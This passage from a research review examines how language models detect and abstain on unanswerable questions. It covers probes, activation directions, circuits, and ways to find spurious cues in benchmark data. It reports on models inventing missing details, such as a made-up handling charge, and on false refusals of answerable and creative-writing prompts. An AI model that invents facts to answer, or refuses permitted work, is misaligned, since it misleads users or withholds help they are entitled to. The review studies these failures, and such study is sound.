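| RefuNQ | 50.7% → 79.1% | 67.7% → 62.6% | 24% → 47% |

Training mainly made the model more willing to abstain on defective questions. Becker and colleagues conclude that refusal behaviour improved because F1 rose on all three tests, but F1 can rise when a model simply refuses more. $d'$, which measures how well a model tells questions apart separately from how willing it is to abstain, fell from about 1.4 to 1.1 on FalseQA, stayed near 1.0 on NEC and rose from about 0.7 to 0.9 on RefuNQ.

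Some of those false abstentions may have been reasonable. The tests label a question answerable if anyone can answer it, but a model with 4 billion parameters can't correctly answer many real search questions. The tests count it as a mistake when the model declines one of these, even though declining is better than giving a wrong answer. Rerunning the declined questions and requiring an answer would show how many the model gets wrong. Other abstentions were clearly mistakes. The model also refused 30 of 541 prompts in an instruction-following test, mostly creative-writing tasks.

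The most informative experiment kept the same prompts and 302 refusals but changed which facts appeared in the other training answers. When the model knew all the facts that required knowledge, it refused 214 of the 500 biography requests. When half were unknown, it refused 13, and when all were unknown, it refused 4. The answers in the last group contained fewer claims, and the experiment covered only one model. Even so, the 302 refusals had almost no effect on the biographies when the rest of the training data taught the model to state facts it didn't know.

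## Is there a general signal of unanswerability inside the model?

When a model answers an unanswerable question, it may have failed to detect that the question has no answer, or it may have detected this and answered anyway. The response looks the same either way, so researchers also examine the model's activations, the numbers each layer computes as it processes the question. They usually train a probe to predict from these numbers whether the question has an answer.

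A probe is trained on a dataset, so it can learn that dataset's artifacts, just as a finetuned model can. Testing the probe on a different dataset may show whether it has.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) gives an example with probes trained to tell true statements from false ones. In some early layers, a probe trained on simple affirmative statements was almost perfect on other statements of that kind. On negated versions its AUROC was about 0, meaning it almost always scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. The probe may have learned to detect whether the words in a statement usually go together. When they do, an affirmative statement is likely to be true and a negated one is likely to be false. Probes in the middle layers worked on both kinds.

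Success on a second dataset isn't conclusive either, because both datasets may contain the same cue. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that probes seemed to predict whether a model's written conclusions were correct, even on new data, but ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, did just as well (0.870 against 0.856). *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) therefore compares each probe with a "transfer floor", the score of a classifier trained and tested on the same data as the probe but given only the wording.

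### A direction that makes the model abstain

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a signal of unanswerability that carries over between four datasets: SQuAD 2.0, RepLiQA, Natural Questions and MuSiQue. They took 4,000 examples from each, half of them unanswerable. For each example, they gave Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT a passage, a question and an instruction to reply "unanswerable" if the passage didn't contain the answer.

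For each layer $\ell$ and each of the last few token positions $p$ before the reply, they averaged the activations over the unanswerable examples and subtracted the average over the answerable ones:

$$\mathbf{v}_{\ell,p} = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{unanswerable}}(\mathbf{h}_{\ell,p}) - \operatorname{mean}_{\text{answerable}}(\mathbf{h}_{\ell,p})$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations for one example. The result, called a difference in means, is the direction from the average answerable example to the average unanswerable one.

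This gives many candidate directions. To choose one, the researchers added each candidate to the model's activations and measured how much more likely the model became to start its reply with "un", the first piece of "unanswerable". They kept the candidate with the largest effect, which always came from near the middle of the network. To classify a new question, they measured how far the model's activations lay along the chosen direction and labeled the question unanswerable if this score passed a threshold.

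A logistic regression classifier can give every number in the activations its own weight. When training and test questions came from the same dataset, the classifier recognised about 87% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 82% to 84% for the direction. On unseen datasets, the classifier's recall fell by an average of 30.2%, compared with 7.4% for the direction.

Recall does not measure false alarms, though. With the direction from SQuAD 2.0, Llama's recall on MuSiQue was 97.9%, but the method also flagged 83.6% of the answerable questions as unanswerable. On a version of F1 that weights the answerable and unanswerable groups equally, the direction beat the classifier by 1.8% to 11.9% on three of the datasets. The exception was MuSiQue, where the classifier led by 8.4% to 12.2%.

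### Moving the threshold

Other properties of a dataset, such as the length of its passages, can raise or lower all of its scores. Suppose answerable questions in one dataset score about 2 and unanswerable ones about 6, so a threshold of 4 separates them. If the scores in another dataset are about 7 and 11, a threshold of 4 labels every question unanswerable. The direction still gives unanswerable questions higher scores, so a threshold of 9 would separate the two groups.

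Lavi and colleagues therefore chose a new threshold for each test dataset and kept the direction the same. The table shows some of their results for Llama before and after this change. The last column is calculated from the reported recall on answerable questions.

| Direction from | Tested on | Unanswerable questions flagged | Answerable questions flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | MuSiQue | 97.9% → 76.7% | 83.6% → 22.8% |
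| MuSiQue | SQuAD 2.0 | 18.5% → 78.1% | 0.4% → 13.0% |
| RepLiQA | Natural Questions | 84.4% → 79.5% | 32.4% → 23.8% |
| Natural Questions | MuSiQue | 96.0% → 95.8% | 71.8% → 70.7% |

The threshold caused most of the problem in the first two rows. On average, directions from other datasets came within 2.6% of directions from the test dataset itself.

The last row is odd. The threshold is chosen to get as close as possible to a perfect result, and even a useless direction could get about as close as this row does by flagging half of each group. The Natural Questions direction also barely changed on SQuAD 2.0 and RepLiQA, so its recalibration may have gone wrong.

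Setting a new threshold requires labelled examples from the new dataset, and a chatbot's developers don't have these for questions users haven't asked yet. The comparison after recalibration also favours the direction, because the classifier kept its old threshold. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that thresholds for detecting harmful requests didn't carry over between datasets either. But in *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a threshold did carry over between grade-school and olympiad mathematics, for a probe that predicts whether a model's reasoning will end in a correct answer.

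### Real questions with artificial gaps

Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, but earlier researchers constructed the unanswerable examples in this version. They took questions whose answers annotators had found and replaced the paragraph containing the answer with a similar one from the same article. They made MuSiQue's unanswerable examples in much the same way. Because these questions were originally answerable, they include few of the vague and malformed queries that, according to Asai and Choi, account for 38% of the unanswerable items in the original Natural Questions.

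Swapping paragraphs also creates wrong labels, because the new paragraph may contain the answer too. Lavi and colleagues read 25 Natural Questions examples that were labeled unanswerable but that their method had classed as answerable, and found that 11 of the labels were wrong. One example asks where in the body the ileum is, and the substitute paragraph describes the ileum as the last part of the small intestine.

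The researchers also tried the directions on SelfAware and CREPE, which have no passages. With new thresholds, F1 was 71.3 to 78.7 on SelfAware and 59.1 to 61.9 on CREPE. The CREPE scores are not far above the roughly 50 expected from guessing, so the directions seem to carry little information about the false premises that people believe. The SelfAware scores are better, and they can't come from fitting the directions to that dataset's style, because the directions were found without using its questions. But the scores may still reflect differences between philosophical forum posts and trivia questions that are unrelated to whether an answer exists.

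### Less even results from Gemma 2

Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results with Gemma 2 in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* They used ordinary linear probes and a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to a single concept. Heindrich and colleagues searched the autoencoder's roughly 131,000 features for individual ones that predicted whether 2,000 SQuAD 2.0 questions were answerable.

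The linear probes reached about 90% accuracy on SQuAD 2.0 and the best single features about 80%. Results elsewhere were uneven:

- On equations with an undefined variable, the probe and several of the features did well.
- On short passages from ACE-whQA, a few features did about as well as the probe.
- On yes/no questions from BoolQ, the features did badly.
- On questions about a named person's age, where the person was either a famous actor or an invented name, the probe did badly but a few features did well.

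Probes trained on different random samples of SQuAD 2.0 questions looked very similar, but their accuracy on the other datasets varied widely.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Lavi and colleagues' classifier is similar to Heindrich and colleagues' probe, and it also transferred poorly. A probe that can weight every activation will use anything that helps on its training set, including artifacts. A difference in means is less able to fit artifacts, and Lavi and colleagues then chose among their directions by their effect on abstention, which most artifacts probably wouldn't influence.

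Heindrich and colleagues also measured accuracy without choosing new thresholds for the new datasets, so unsuitable thresholds may explain some of the failures they found. Their test sets also differ more from one another. For example, whether the model can answer the question about an actor's age depends on what it learned about the actor in training, not on a passage. There is no obvious reason why a signal that a passage lacks the answer should also detect gaps in what the model learned.

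Poor transfer doesn't rule out a general signal either, as *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) argues about truthfulness probes. Heindrich and colleagues found a feature with over 80% accuracy for each of their datasets, but searching on SQuAD 2.0 didn't find the features that worked best on other datasets.

### One signal or several?

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, grouped six datasets by why their questions lack an answer. Two contain broken mathematics problems (SUM and UMWP), two contain questions whose passage lacks the answer (SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue), and two contain questions that nobody can answer (SelfAware and KUQ). They trained probes on six recent open models and scored the probes by AUROC, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

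| Trained on | Tested on | AUROC across models |
|---|---|---|
| SUM or UMWP | The other one | 0.77–0.97 |
| SQuAD 2.0 or MuSiQue | The other one | 0.77–0.90 |
| Mathematics or SQuAD 2.0 | The other one | 0.38–0.94 |
| SelfAware | SUM | 0.46–0.57 |

Transfer was reliable between datasets whose questions lack an answer for the same reason. Wording alone doesn't explain this, because each unanswerable example in SUM and MuSiQue has a nearly identical answerable partner, and a classifier based on word frequencies did no better than chance on either dataset. Quirks in o3-mini's phrasing can't explain the transfer between SUM and UMWP either, but the kinds of edit the two datasets share might.

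When probes trained on one reason for unanswerability were tested on another, the results varied widely across models and layers. Probes trained on SelfAware scored about 0.995 on SelfAware but were close to chance on SUM. This might mean that models represent "nobody knows" separately from "something is missing", but the probes may simply have learned the style of the questions. SelfAware and KUQ both take their answerable and unanswerable questions from different sources, and a word-frequency classifier scored 0.94 on each dataset.

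Kamiński and colleagues tested this by removing the part of the activations that could be predicted from the words. The SelfAware probes then scored above 0.65 on SUM in three of the six models, so style had been hiding some of the transfer. In the other three, the two kinds of question still looked separate. The researchers leave the matter unresolved.

The probes also failed in conversations where a user gave the details of a task one message at a time. In three of the four models tested, probes from the middle and late layers were no better than chance at detecting whether the user had given enough information yet. People often ask for help this way, so a signal that works on single questions may be of limited use.

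### Reasoning models that register the flaw and answer anyway

Even if the activations distinguish broken problems from intact ones, models still answer some of the broken ones. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* tested five reasoning models on SUM. The prompt instructed them to reply "I don't know" and explain why if a problem lacked information. When they failed to abstain, some invented the missing detail, such as a $9.99 handling charge that was not in the problem. Others repeated themselves until they reached the output limit, often after writing that the problem lacked information.

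The researchers interrupted the failed attempts at various points and asked for an answer. Models that had gone in circles then abstained correctly in more than half of cases. When asked why the problem was unanswerable, models often gave the right explanation. But that question is leading, because it tells the model that something is wrong. Asking the same question about intact problems would show how readily models invent a flaw.

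A second line of evidence comes from probes trained on activations from 2,000 pairs of broken and intact problems. The probes became more accurate as the reasoning went on, and most passed 80% accuracy by the end. Part of that rise may be trivial, because once a model has written that a value is missing, a probe can pick up that statement.

The strongest evidence comes from using the probe to intervene. When it indicated that a problem was probably broken, the researchers inserted a warning that information might be missing and told the model not to make assumptions, without retraining it. They separately checked whether each model gave the right reason for abstaining, using explanations written by GPT-4o as a reference. The table gives results for three of the models before and after the intervention.

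| Model | Abstained on broken problems | Abstained with the right reason | Correct on intact problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% → 60.9% | 14.4% → 53.2% | 62.0% → 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% → 73.9% | 19.4% → 61.9% | 69.7% → 67.3% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% → 78.2% | 48.2% → 69.0% | 66.6% → 65.0% |

The second column is important because a warning could make a model abstain without finding the flaw. After the intervention, 84% to 88% of abstentions came with the right reason, only slightly less than before. The models could evidently identify what information was missing in many problems they would otherwise have answered. "Knowingly" may still be too strong, since some models may have found the flaw only after the warning told them to look for one.

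### How a model commits to an answer

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, tried to find which parts of a model produce this failure. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on KUQ, SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue. Before a model writes anything, it gives each possible first token $t$ a score $z_t$. The researchers listed 17 tokens that usually begin an abstention, such as "Unfortunately" and "Cannot". With $\mathcal{A}$ for this set and $\mathcal{C}$ for all other tokens, they defined a margin:

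$$\Delta = \max_{t \in \mathcal{C}} z_t - \max_{t \in \mathcal{A}} z_t$$

A positive margin means the model is about to answer, and the sign matched what the model did 97.6% of the time. The margin separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.64 to 0.91, depending on the model and dataset, but it was positive on 27% of the unanswerable questions. So the margin was usually lower when a question had no answer, but often not low enough to make the model abstain.

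To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues put adjustable gates on many of the model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They then added pressure to open every gate in one run and to close every gate in another. The components that mattered were those whose gates resisted this pressure, and they made up about 5% of the model in the median case.

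According to the researchers, components that promote answering act early, and those that promote abstaining act later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Amplifying the answering components almost eliminated false abstention, but the model still answered many unanswerable questions even when the abstaining components were amplified a thousandfold.

The labels for the two groups are misleading. They depend on whether a component adds more to the margin on answerable or unanswerable questions, not on which way it pushes. A component that pushes towards answering in both cases counts as "abstention-promoting" if it pushes harder on unanswerable questions. Removing the "commitment-promoting" components also made the model answer more often, despite their name. It switched 31.7% of the test questions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Nguyen and colleagues conclude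 that these components carry much of the information that separates the two kinds of question, which doesn't fit a simple contest between an early push and a late correction.

They then trained a small network that uses the activity of these components to decide when to abstain. Its accuracy was 12.2 percentage points higher than the margin's, and false abstention fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. Without further training, it also beat the margin on two held-out datasets, HotpotQA and SelfAware, in all ten models and two larger ones. The average gain was 6.9 points.

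Both held-out datasets closely resemble training data. HotpotQA's unanswerable questions lack their supporting passages, much like MuSiQue's. SelfAware is so similar to KUQ that Kamiński and colleagues' word-frequency classifiers transferred between the two with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.91. The held-out results are therefore evidence of transfer between questions that are unanswerable for the same reason. A test on CREPE or on broken mathematics problems would be more demanding.

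### Refusing for lack of knowledge and refusing for safety

A direction chosen for its effect on abstention might represent missing information or only the decision to decline. Adding Lavi and colleagues' direction to the activations at full strength made the models abstain on 96.8% of unanswerable questions, but also on 95.2% of answerable ones.

In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched requests that can be used to examine this. In each set, one request concerns something fictional or unsupported, so the model should decline for lack of knowledge. Another concerns something real but sensitive, such as a private person's phone number, so the model should decline on safety grounds. The other two are controls, each with a small edit that makes the request fine to answer.

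Each kind of refusal has a direction in the model's activations, computed as the difference in means between the refused requests and their controls. At the layer where the two directions were most similar, their cosine similarity was 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, on a scale where about 0 means they have nothing in common and 1 means they are identical. Shared wording doesn't explain this, because the activations for the two kinds of refused request were less similar to each other than the activations for the two sets of controls.

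Probes trained to separate unsafe requests from their controls also separated knowledge-based refusals from their controls, with 80% to 86% accuracy. Probes trained on the knowledge-based refusals and their controls were only 58% to 63% accurate at separating unsafe requests from their controls. The two kinds of refusal diverged sharply only in the last few layers, where the difference between them corresponded to words such as "presently" for lack of knowledge and "illegal" or "privacy" for safety.

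A probe trained only on harmful and harmless requests, with no examples of missing information, could detect most of the knowledge-based refusals. Transfer from one dataset to another therefore doesn't show that a probe detects missing information, because it may instead detect that the model is about to decline. This is more likely in Son and colleagues' data, because they kept only sets in which all six models refused the requests they should refuse and answered the controls.

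This objection doesn't apply to all of the evidence. In the study of reasoning models, the probe identified many problems that the models would otherwise have answered, so it can't have detected only a decision to decline. Lavi and colleagues' direction also detected more unanswerable questions than the models did when told to abstain.

*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) offers more direct evidence that steering can change a model's words without changing the knowledge behind them. Steering Qwen3-1.7B's activations towards refusal made most of its wrong answers begin like refusals, but only about a third of these became actual refusals. Forcing the model to start with the same word, without steering, worked equally well. Steering away from refusal turned most refusals into made-up answers and left the correct answers unchanged.

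### What a transferable signal implies for training

Evidently, these models can often distinguish a question with missing information from a complete one before the kinds of abstention training described earlier. That would explain how Liang and colleagues raised a small model's abstention rate so much with a few examples in the prompt. Similarly, when Kamiński and colleagues used their probe to make a model abstain, the share of questions handled correctly rose from 32–43% to 52–61%, but a one-line instruction to abstain did better, at 58–66%.

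The signal may come partly from earlier training. Kazei found that a probe that predicts whether an answer will be correct kept 81% of its advantage over simpler baselines on new datasets in Llama 3.2 3B, but not in the Qwen and Gemma models. Llama 3's developers had trained it to refuse questions that it would otherwise answer confidently and wrongly. The published reports on Qwen and Gemma describe no similar training.

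If a model can already recognize unanswerable questions, abstention training can fail by not connecting that ability to the model's response. Training on synthetic questions rewards the model for saying "I don't know" whether it relies on this internal signal or on an editing trace. To tell these apart, researchers could fit a probe before training, using questions from a different source, and then test the trained model on complete questions that contain the editing trace and incomplete ones that don't. If the model's abstentions matched the probe's predictions, training would have connected an existing ability to the response. Abstaining whenever the trace was present would mean that it had learned a shortcut.

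## How can spurious cues be found and removed?

Researchers have to identify an editing trace before they can test whether a model relies on it. They can search the dataset for the trace, test how a trained model reacts, or change the training and see what the model learns instead.

### Six features that ignore the question

A neural classifier that sees only part of the input can show that something gives the label away, but not what. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) therefore used six features that a person can read: the number of negation words, whether the text opens with one, the share of hedging words such as "probably", the number of words, their average length, and how varied they are. They computed these for the answers in the newer version of TruthfulQA, which pairs each of its 790 questions with one true and one false answer. A logistic regression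 on these features labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly without seeing the questions, with an AUROC of 0.715.

Most of that came from negation. The word "nothing" appears in 61 of the true answers and none of the false ones, because many TruthfulQA questions concern superstitions and the truth is often that nothing happens. The cue still lets a model score above chance without knowing any facts.

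In HaluEval QA, a benchmark whose false answers were written by a language model, the same features reached an AUROC of 0.973. The false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. A later benchmark, HaluBench, took 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval QA, so it has the same problem.

To clean TruthfulQA, Namjoo and colleagues wrote an algorithm called Audit-Prune:

1. Fit the logistic regression and measure its AUROC on pairs it did not train on.
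2. If the AUROC is above a target, here 0.53, score every pair by how strongly it reinforces the cues.
3. Remove the pair with the highest score, refit the classifier and repeat.
4. After reaching the target, restore any removed pair that can return without pushing the AUROC back above it.

The score for pair $i$ is

$$b_i = \sum_f |\beta_f|\,|\Delta z_{i,f}|\;\mathbf{1}\!\left[\Delta z_{i,f}\,\overline{\Delta z}_f > 0\right],$$

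where $\Delta z_{i,f}$ is the difference between the true and false answer on feature $f$, $\overline{\Delta z}_f$ is the average difference across the dataset, and $\beta_f$ is the weight the classifier gives that feature. The last term is 1 if the pair follows the general pattern and 0 if it goes against it. A pair whose true answer has two more negations than its false answer gets a high score. The reverse pair gets nothing for that feature and stays, because it helps to balance the data.

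The algorithm kept 476 pairs, with an AUROC of 0.528. It kept all nine pairs in the "subjective" category but only 6 of 22 on superstitions and 1 of 10 on politics, so the cleaned benchmark tests somewhat different knowledge.

Namjoo and colleagues then tested whether cleaning the data helps models trained on it. They built truth classifiers on top of nine language models and evaluated them on 131 new questions whose false answers had the negations, hedges and extra length. Training on the cleaned data significantly improved five of the nine classifiers. With Llama-3.2-3B, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 45.0%, still below the 50% expected from guessing, so that classifier had apparently found traces of the old pattern in the cleaned data.

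### Adapting the audit to questions

For unanswerable questions, each pair would consist of an answerable question and its edited version. The features would have to change, because different methods of editing leave different traces. The following would be a reasonable start:

| Feature | Trace it might catch |
|---|---|
| Number of negation words | "Never" and "n't" in SQuAD 2.0 |
| Number of vague quantities, such as "some" | Ambiguous facts in UMWP and SUM |
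| Length compared with the other question in the pair | Deleted facts or added conditions |
| How improbable a small language model finds the wording | Clumsy machine edits |
| Number of statements minus number of unknown prices | Deleted links in TreeCut |
| Share of the question's names missing from the passage | Swapped names |

Pruning on the last feature would remove good examples. "What did the UGSS release?" has no answer because the passage discusses the USGS, so checking the name is part of the task. It would be better to report how well the feature predicts that a question is unanswerable, and then test whether a model relies on it when it shouldn't, such as when the user has misspelt a name.

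Both questions in a pair must also go in the same set, either training or test. Otherwise, the classifier's score could rise or fall because it recognises the partner of a question it saw in training.

### Removing whatever is easy to predict

Hand-picked features can only find cues that somebody thought of. Adversarial filtering takes the opposite approach and removes examples that a classifier finds easy, whatever the reason. The best-known version, AFLite, first appeared in *WinoGrande* (2019), a dataset of commonsense puzzles. Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, applied it to SNLI:

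1. Train RoBERTa on a tenth of the data, discard that tenth, and use the model to turn each remaining example into a list of numbers.
2. Split the examples at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and have it predict the labels of the other.
3. Give each example a predictability score, which is the share of these predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the most predictable examples and repeat until few predictable ones remain or the dataset reaches a minimum size.

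Filtering cut SNLI from about 550,000 examples to 182,000, and RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 92% to 62%. The filter also removes examples that are easy for reasons other than artifacts, so the 30-point drop alone doesn't show that artifacts caused it.

Better evidence comes from HANS, a test whose hypotheses reuse the premise's words but don't follow from it. RoBERTa trained on all of SNLI scored 88.4%, 28.2% and 21.7% on the three kinds of non-entailed pair in HANS. After training on the filtered third, it scored 94.1%, 46.3% and 38.5%. Training on a random third gave only 56.6%, 19.6% and 13.8%, so the choice of examples mattered. The filtered data made little difference on most other tests.

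Namjoo and colleagues also ran AFLite on TruthfulQA. With 476 pairs left, their six features still had an AUROC of 0.603, compared with 0.528 after Audit-Prune. The comparison is biased towards Audit-Prune, because Audit-Prune keeps removing pairs until this score is low enough. AFLite may have removed other cues that the six features don't measure.

AFLite poses a particular risk for unanswerable questions because it tends to keep mislabelled examples, whose labels classifiers seldom predict. About 13% of o3-mini's edits in SUM were faulty. In the worst case, a filter that kept a third of the edits would keep all the faulty ones, and the error rate would rise to 39%. Anyone who filters such data should therefore check the labels again afterwards.

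Neither method can remove a cue that every pair shares. Each unanswerable TreeCut problem is missing one statement, so every pair reinforces the cue equally and the algorithm would have to delete the whole dataset to remove it. Pruning also can't add types of question that the dataset lacks. If SQuAD 2.0 contains few questions that the passage doesn't address, a pruned version will contain even fewer. An audit of the questions alone can't help remove cues that also depend on the passage.

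### Testing a trained model with small edits

A cue in the data matters only if a model uses it. To test this, *UNMASK* has a language model propose each cue as a short piece of code, such as one that checks for the word "never". The code runs on the whole dataset, and the method keeps only cues that predict a label in two separate parts of it. It then checks whether the trained classifier tends to follow the cue on examples where the cue points to the wrong label. Finally, a language model rewrites examples to remove the cue but keep the meaning, and the researchers measure how much the classifier's prediction changes. In a test on sentiment, the method found cues in the data but none that the classifier was using, and trying to remove them from the classifier didn't help.

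Contrast sets use the opposite kind of edit, which changes the correct label but leaves most of the wording alone. Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) made them for ten datasets in *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*. One sentence says that a colonel "followed a normal progression once she was picked" as an astronaut. Replacing "once" with "before" reverses the order of events, so a model that interprets the sentence correctly should change its answer.

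"Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets" recommends that a dataset's own makers write the edits without watching how a model responds, because the edits would otherwise target that model's particular weaknesses. AGent has this problem, since it kept the questions that certain encoders had tried to answer. One person can write roughly 1,000 examples in about a week, and models did up to 25% worse on these examples than on the original tests.

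Gardner and colleagues also measure consistency, which is how often a model gets every version of an example right. Suppose a test of unanswerable questions includes each question twice, once with a passage that answers it and once with a passage that doesn't. A model that looks only at the question will abstain both times or neither time. Its accuracy will be 50%, which could be mistaken for weak ability, but its consistency will be zero.

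A contrast set can only expose a failure. A model may pass because nobody wrote the edit that would have caught it.

### Editing a question without making it unanswerable

Most tests of abstention compare edited unanswerable questions with unedited answerable ones, so the two groups differ in both answerability and editing. Adding a third group of questions that have had the same kind of edit but are still answerable makes it possible to separate the two effects.

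In an invented example, a model abstains at these rates:

| | Passage contains the answer | Passage lacks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited question | 5% | 40% |
| Edited question | 60% | 90% |

An ordinary benchmark would include only the unedited answerable questions, where the model abstains 5% of the time, and the edited unanswerable ones, where it abstains 90% of the time. The model correctly chooses whether to answer on 92.5% of those questions, and the difference in abstention is 85 points. But editing a question while keeping it answerable also raises abstention, from 5% to 60%. So 55 of the 85 points come from the edit and 30 from the missing answer.

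The remaining group, unedited questions with a passage that lacks the answer, provides a check by dividing the difference a second way. With this group as the intermediate step, the missing answer accounts for 35 points (from 5% to 40%) and the edit for 50 (from 40% to 90%). The two divisions won't always agree this closely. If they disagree a lot, the edit and the missing answer are interacting, and no single figure describes the effect of either.

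Control edits, which leave a question answerable, have to be as noticeable as the edits that make one unanswerable. Replacing "big" with "large" would be too subtle to compare with replacing "native" with "foreign". A stricter control would keep the question about Bermuda's foreign mammals but name those mammals in a sentence added to the passage. The other passages would then each need an irrelevant sentence added, so that length doesn't become a new cue.

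Edited questions might also be harder to answer, in which case some of the extra abstention would be reasonable. Asking the model again and requiring an answer would show whether it could have answered them.

This control can also improve training, as Fu and colleagues found when they kept edited questions that still had answers. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) uses a similar idea for reward models, which score a chatbot's responses. Improving one quality of a response can accidentally change others, such as its style. The method therefore adds pairs of responses to questions where that quality is irrelevant and labels them as ties. This teaches the model to ignore whatever else changed.

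### Which shortcuts are easiest to learn

When several cues could explain the same labels, it helps to know which one a model will learn most easily. In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) measured this with minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send a dataset's labels to someone who already has the inputs. Labels that follow an easily learned pattern take fewer bits.

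To estimate it, they divided the data into portions. A model trained on the first portion predicts the labels in the second, a new model trained on the first two predicts the third, and so on. The total cost is

$$\text{cost} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\;\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\,B_k} \log_2 \frac{1}{q_k(y \mid x)},$$

where $K$ is the number of portions, $B_k$ is the set of examples in portion $k$, and $q_k(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model trained on all the earlier portions gives to the correct label $y$ for input $x$. For the first portion, every possible label gets the same probability. Giving the correct label a probability of 0.5 costs 1 bit, and giving it 0.9 costs only 0.15 bits. A model that needs few examples to find the pattern soon stops paying much.

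Researchers built training sets in which only one of three shortcuts worked: taking the answer from the first sentence, taking it from the sentence most similar to the question, or choosing the only phrase of the right type. The table shows how many thousands of bits each shortcut required.

| Shortcut that works | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | Natural Questions, BERT | Natural Questions, RoBERTa |
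|---|---|---|---|---|
| First sentence | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Most similar sentence | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Only phrase of the right type | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

The first-sentence shortcut was the easiest to learn in three of the four comparisons. When all three shortcuts worked in the training data, the models relied on it more than on the other two.

A shortcut with a low total isn't always the one a model learns first. On multiple-choice questions, the models initially favoured options that shared words with the passage and only later came to prefer options containing a telltale word, even though the telltale word had the lower total. Finding the order in which a model learns shortcuts therefore requires testing it during training.

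Shinoda and colleagues then added examples on which a shortcut fails. BERT did as well on these as on examples where the shortcut works once they made up 70% of the data for the first-sentence shortcut, 80% for the telltale word and 90% for shared words. For the other two shortcuts in the table, a gap remained at almost every proportion. A few counterexamples are therefore unlikely to be enough to remove a shortcut. But part of the remaining gap may not be due to shortcuts, because a question that closely matches one sentence is easier for a careful reader too.

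All of these questions had answers, and the models were small. The same method could compare editing traces by using two equally large training sets, one in which only negation predicts the label and one in which only awkward wording does.

### Leaving out one way of making questions

A model that has learned to notice when a passage lacks an answer should do so even for questions made by a method it never saw in training. Researchers could test this with questions from four sources, such as crowdworkers, a word-swapping program, a language model and a program that pairs questions with the wrong passages. They would train on three sources and test on the fourth, then repeat this with each source held out. Training on either AGent or SQuAD 2.0 and testing on the other amounts to a two-source version of this test, and abstention transferred poorly in both directions.

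*Semantic Flip* (2026) tries something similar with the household-robot questions in AbstainEQA. It makes answerable examples unanswerable by rewriting the question or erasing the relevant object from the video. A small classifier then learns to detect the unanswerable examples from a vision-language model's activations. The rewritten questions covered three of AbstainEQA's five categories. On the other two, the classifier caught 89% of questions about unavailable information and 68% of those in a category called "actionability limitation".

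The paper attributes this to a "structural abstention signal" rather than category-specific wording. But the classifier also flagged 48% of the answerable questions, so 68% is only 20 points above its false-alarm rate. The 89% is more impressive, though that category wasn't entirely new to the classifier, because erasing an object from a video also makes information unavailable. Each of the two groups had fewer than 40 questions.

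Separately generated question sets can also share spurious cues. Two sets edited by the same language model may have the same odd phrasing, and SUM and UMWP use the same five kinds of edit, although their editors differ. Holding out editors and kinds of edit separately is safer.

### Training on scrambled answers

A control for abstention training would use the same questions and responses but break the connection between them. If a model trained on this data still improved, the improvement couldn't have come from learning which questions lack an answer.

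Yin (2026), in *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, tried this on a related task, judging whether evidence supports a claim about cause and effect. Some claims had a statistical flaw, such as ignoring people who didn't respond to a survey. The prompts told the model to act on the analysis and didn't invite it to look for flaws. Yin compared four models with 14 billion parameters:

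| Model | Correctly refused flawed claims | Wrongly refused valid claims |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, no further training | 25% | 8.9% |
| R1-Distill-14B, trained for general reasoning | 10% | 28.5% |
| Qwen, trained on claims with the right judgements | 100% | 1.1% |
| Qwen, same training with claims and judgements scrambled | 5% | 91.1% |

Both trained Qwen models first imitated example responses and then received reinforcement learning, with another language model judging their responses. The gap between 1.1% and 91.1% shows that the right pairings mattered a great deal. But the scrambled training, which Yin had predicted would change little, made the model much worse, so the untrained model's 8.9% is a better baseline for measuring the benefit.

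The 91.1% is also uncertain because it comes from an automatic judge that Yin calls untrustworthy on this material. On the flawed claims, that judge rated 56.2% of the placebo model's responses correct, while raters that weren't told which model had written them, also language models, accepted only 5.0%. The 1.1% was measured on 281 valid claims, all but five of which resembled the training data.

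A placebo with scrambled judgements can't rule out shortcuts, because scrambling breaks the judgements' link to both the flaw and any telltale wording. A model that had learned only the wording would beat the placebo as easily as one that had learned to recognise the flaw.

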